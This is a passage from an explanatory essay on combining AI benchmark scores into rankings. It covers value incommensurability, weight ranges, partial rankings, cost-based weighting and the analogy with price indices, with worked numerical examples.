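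In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this resembles the old argument that nobody is bald, since losing one hair never makes anyone bald. If "comparable" is vague, each step can seem true and the conclusion can still be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, other philosophers think "better" is vague in these cases, or that one option is better and we don't know which.

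If Chang is right, no single number can represent overall quality correctly, because of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. A range of weights can do better. Suppose a buyer thinks coding should count for between 40% and 60%, with writing making up the rest, but has no reason to choose any exact figure:

| Model | Coding | Writing | Overall if coding counts 40% | Overall if coding counts 60% |
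|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| A, slightly improved | 91 | 60 | 72.4 | 78.6 |
| B | 70 | 78 | 74.8 | 73.2 |
| C | 85 | 50 | 64.0 | 71.0 |

The improved A beats the original A at every weight, but it still loses to B when coding counts for 40%. This pattern, which also appeared with the tea and the coffee, fits the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal that two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either.

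The buyer can still rule out C. A is better than C at both coding and writing. C is a better coder than B, but B is better overall at every weight in the range. The result is a partial ranking, in which A and B are above C but neither is above the other.

### How far the weights matter

In practice, changing the weights often makes little difference to how models rank. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking work, weights its criteria at 1, 3, 5 or 10. Changing these to 1, 9, 25 and 100 moved no model by more than one place, nor did the other schemes it tried. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of financial tasks, found the same five models at the top when it gave its two groups of measures equal weight. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) tests how far models change their tone to suit the prompt. The same four models led and the same two came last under every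 combined score it tried, but the order of the top three depended on the weights.

Such results support reporting groups of models instead of exact ranks. But each of these benchmarks combines merits within a single field, where a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at the others. Weights probably matter more when the merits are as different as accuracy, price and warmth. When counting merits leads to a circle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. Someone can then choose from that group based on what they need the model for.

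If a model has a specific use, the weights can often be based on that use. Suppose a company has 700 coding requests and 300 writing requests a month, and the scores are success rates. A would complete 810 requests and B 724. But if each failed piece of code costs the company $10, because its tests catch the fault, and each badly written letter costs $50, because it reaches a customer, B is the better choice. A would fail on 70 pieces of code and 120 letters, which would cost $6,700, while B would fail on 210 and 66, which would cost $5,400. The company can look up all these figures in its own records.

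A general leaderboard has no such records, so somebody has to choose the tasks and decide how often each occurs. Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its average performance over a range of tasks. They add that two models can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) suggests replacing one leaderboard with a few. It found that users' votes showed clearer preferences when grouped by language and task than when grouped at random. Preferences in an overall ranking therefore look weaker partly because it combines votes from people who want different things.

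### The example of price indices

Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation. Suppose bread becomes 10% more expensive and phones become 20% cheaper. Prices have risen by 4% for a household that spends 80% of its money on bread and 20% on phones, but fallen by 14% for one that spends 20% on bread and 80% on phones. Statisticians have to choose a basket of goods, and no basket is right for everyone. Governments still use price indices to adjust pensions, because anyone can find out what is in the basket and check what it costs.

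An index of model quality could be as respectable as a consumer price index if its makers published the basket of benchmarks and said whose needs it represents. However, prices share a common unit, and household spending shows how much of each good people buy. Benchmark scores have no common unit, and they come with no similar record of how much people need each skill. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, each benchmark's influence depends on statistical fit, not on how much anyone needs the skill it tests.

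### Facts about models and disagreements about wants

Model A codes better and model B writes better, whatever weights we give to coding and writing. We need weights only because neither model is better at everything. How much each skill should count depends not on the models but on the user's situation, such as how many letters a company sends and what a bad one costs, and on what people want. Two parents may agree that one model gets their child through homework faster and another teaches the child more, and still choose differently. A better benchmark would not settle their disagreement.

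People can find out which kind of disagreement they are having by comparing their predictions. In the dispute over GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, suppose Astra's critics expect it to misunderstand 20 requests in 100 and its defenders expect 5. Testers can settle that by giving Astra requests from ordinary users and asking those users whether it did what they meant. If both sides expect 20 and only the critics mind, they disagree about how important understanding users is compared with solving very hard problems.
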